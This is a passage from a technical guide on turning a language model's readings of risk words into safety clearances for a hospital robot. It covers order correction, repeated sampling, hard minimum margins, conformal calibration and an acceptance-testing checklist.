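The larger problem is that the fitting uses only the model's own judgements. It makes the numbers consistent with each other but doesn't correct a model that underestimates every hazard. To match the safety margins to what is actually needed, engineers would have to fit the numbers to real outcomes, such as the rate of near misses.

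### Repairing the order

Software can also correct a ladder after the model has answered. In the earlier example, the model gave "crowded" 0.8 m and "packed" 0.7 m. Isotonic regression adjusts the numbers so that they never fall from one word to the next, while keeping the total squared change as small as possible. Here it replaces the two reversed clearances with their average, 0.75 m.

| Clearance in metres | "Empty" | "Quiet" | "Busy" | "Crowded" | "Packed" |
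|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Running maximum | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Isotonic regression lowers the clearance for "crowded" by 5 cm, although nothing suggests that 0.80 m was too much. The running maximum avoids this because it never lowers a clearance. It gives each word the largest clearance that the model has assigned to it or to any milder word. For speed limits, the equivalent is the running minimum.

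With the running maximum, a single high answer near the bottom of the ladder can raise the margins for all the words above it. If the model gave "empty" 0.9 m by mistake, all five words would get 0.9 m. Isotonic regression would give 0.63 m to the first three words and 0.75 m to the other two. Engineers should therefore apply the running maximum to averages over many runs and rewordings rather than to single answers.

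Both methods still give "crowded" and "packed" the same clearance, so a nurse who switches from one to the other sees no change. They also need the model's clearance for every word in the same situation. When a nurse says "packed", the software must either ask the model about the milder words too or use a stored list of clearances for that kind of corridor.

### Asking several times

Asking the model several times and combining its answers reduces the variation between runs. Suppose a model answers 0.5 m for "busy" 60% of the time and 0.7 m the other 40%. If the software asks once, the robot gets the larger clearance on 40% of trips. If the software asks five times and takes the largest answer, the robot gets 0.7 m on 92% of trips, since the chance of five low answers is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Taking the 90th percentile of 20 answers has a similar effect and is less sensitive to one absurd value.

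As with repeated danger ratings, this can't help when every answer is too low. If the model answers 0.3 m every time, the 90th percentile is also 0.3 m. There is little direct evidence of how much this remedy improves a robot's margins.

### Minimum margins

A hard minimum margin is a limit in ordinary software that the language model can't lower. For the hospital robot at 0.8 m/s, it could be the stopping distance of 0.52 m. If the model outputs 0.30 m, the robot still keeps 0.52 m. The limit has to come from the robot's physics, because a safety filter that takes its distance from the model, like the one Feng and colleagues built, will enforce that distance even when it is too small. A gripper needs two limits, one to prevent slipping and one to prevent crushing.

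A driving simulation shows that an independent safety rule can help. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, users told a car that an icy road was dry. Five older language models mostly relied on this claim and set the initial friction estimate at 0.82 to 0.90 on average, when the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. A separate rule allowed only steering and throttle commands that kept the predicted chance of staying near the lane centre high enough. With this rule, the car was within 3 m of the centre 94% to 100% of the time on the first run, depending on the language model. With two other controllers, it was within that distance 19% to 78% of the time.

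All three controllers measured the friction while driving and corrected the estimate to about 0.35, so the correction alone can't explain the difference, which probably came from the safety rule. But the language model also chose whether "near the centre" meant 3, 5 or 10 m, so a request for riskier driving could loosen the rule. In a real vehicle, engineers should set a fixed limit themselves.

A minimum can also erase the differences between words. The model in the first section gave 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 m for "busy", "crowded" and "packed", and a minimum of 0.52 m would replace all three. Engineers can avoid this by asking the model for extra distance beyond the minimum. The same three answers would then give margins of 0.72, 0.82 and 0.92 m, if the corridor is wide enough.

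### Calibration on held-out cases

If a model regularly sets safety margins too small, engineers can correct it by measuring its errors on cases they didn't use to design the system. A method called conformal prediction turns these errors into a correction with a known success rate.

Suppose engineers have established the necessary clearance in 19 situations. In each one, they subtract the model's clearance from the necessary one to get the shortfall. They sort the 19 shortfalls from smallest to largest, take the 18th, say 0.25 m, and add it to every later clearance the model gives. If the next situation comes from the same mix as the first 19, its shortfall is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among all 20. It therefore has at most a 2 in 20 chance of exceeding the 0.25 m added, so the corrected clearance is large enough at least 90% of the time.

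The 90% guarantee is an average over all situations. The clearance could be enough 99% of the time with staff and only 70% with patients, so engineers should calibrate the clearance separately for each group. The guarantee also no longer holds if the robot moves to a different kind of ward.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoSMO*, used conformal prediction for a related problem. Their robot had to keep a set distance from each type of object, but its vision model often misidentified objects. The robot therefore considered every label that was plausible after calibration, not just the most likely one, and kept the largest distance any of them required. The researchers tested this on 2,195 simulated trips, ending a trip if the robot came too close to an object.

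| Distance the robot kept | Came too close | Reached all its targets |
|---|---|---|
| For the most likely label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| The largest for any plausible label | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| The same maximum for every object | 8.9% | 8.7% |

Calibration prevented about a quarter of the violations. Using the maximum margin everywhere prevented slightly more, but the robot reached its targets much less often. Success was low with every method, partly because the extra distances blocked narrow doorways.

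A robot could treat an ambiguous risk word the same way, by keeping the largest margin that any plausible reading requires. But it would need a different rule for words it can't interpret. The robot in *CoSMO* added no extra distance when no label was plausible, whereas an unknown warning should trigger a large margin or a question. Wang and colleagues calibrated object labels, not distances, so their results don't show how well the method would work for "crowded".

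### Reading the number back and asking questions

Before setting off, the robot can tell the nurse, "I'll stay 0.8 m from people and drive at up to 0.4 m/s." The nurse can then notice if a value is too high or too low, which a phrase like "a larger gap" would hide. The numbers should be in the message itself, because many people don't open a separate table.

Users may dislike the numbers at first. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores out of ten to its verbal probabilities. Its members initially resisted because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but got used to them. They were writing and reading reports, so their experience doesn't show how often a nurse would notice a wrong distance. The nurse can picture 0.8 m in the corridor but probably doesn't know how far the robot travels before it stops. Reading the number back can therefore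 correct a misunderstood word, but the robot still needs a minimum margin.

A question is useful when a word has several plausible meanings that call for different margins. With a patient at risk, for example, the best clearance is 0.6 m if "possible" means 10% and 0.9 m if it means 60%. The two possible mistakes have very different costs:

- If the nurse means 60% and the robot keeps 0.6 m, the total cost is 6.8 units of delay above the minimum.
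- If the nurse means 10% and the robot keeps 0.9 m, the total cost is only 1.4 units above the minimum.

A robot that keeps 0.9 m by default therefore gains at most 1.4 units by asking, which may not justify interrupting the nurse. If the corridor is too narrow for 0.9 m, asking is much more valuable, because the answer determines whether the robot can pass at all.

The model may not recognise that a word is ambiguous. Engineers can list known cases such as "possible" in advance, or have the software ask for clarification when the model's repeated answers form two clusters. They also have to write a prompt that allows the model to ask questions, which the engineers of the driving system described above did not do.

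### An acceptance checklist

Testers should run each test twice, once on the model alone and once on the complete system, because a minimum margin set by the system can hide a poor number produced by the model. They should use test cases that nobody used to write the prompt or fit a correction.

| Test | What to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | Requests such as "keep 0.70 m from people" | Every case in which a different value reaches the controller |
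| Repeats | The same prompt 20 times in new conversations | Standard deviation, least cautious answer and number of missing actions |
| Rewordings | At least five harmless versions of each message | Variation beyond that between repeats |
| Order | The full ladder and a prompt with no risk word, from low, middle and high starting margins | Largest reversal in metres, tied pairs, and the difference between the lowest and highest margins |
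| Agreement with people | The same questions for the staff who will instruct the robot | Average gap with and without its sign, and the share of answers inside people's middle 80% |
| Irrelevant facts | Changes of tone, name and language | Average size of the shift, ignoring its direction |
| Actual need | Cases with a measured or calculated requirement, including several mild hazards at once | Share of margins that are too small, largest shortfall, and average cost with shortfalls weighted more heavily |
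| Corrections | The complete system on all of these cases | How often each correction changed the model's number, and how often the robot got stuck |

The last test can show that the language model contributes very little. If the minimum replaces the model's clearance in 95% of cases, the robot is almost always using one fixed distance, and engineers could remove the model from that decision.

Testers should set the pass limits before they see the results, and they need enough runs to show that a robot meets those limits. If a robot has no failures in 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Repeats of one prompt don't count as independent, for the reasons given earlier.

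Engineers have to rerun the full set of tests whenever the model, the prompt, the tool definition or the sampling settings change, and also when the robot's brakes or load change or it moves to a ward with different patients or staff. After a model update, they also have to refit any learned mapping, corrected ladder or conformal correction, because these were fitted to the old model's answers. A minimum margin based on stopping distance can stay the same, since it depends only on the robot.

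Using the same prompts before and after an update lets testers compare the two models word by word. The overall average can stay the same even if the clearance grows for "quiet" and shrinks for "packed". If the provider can change the model without notice, a small daily test is also worth running. Testing five words in four situations, with five rewordings of each prompt, takes 100 calls. If the answers shift by more than their usual variation, the robot should use a fixed cautious margin until testers have repeated the full set of prompts.
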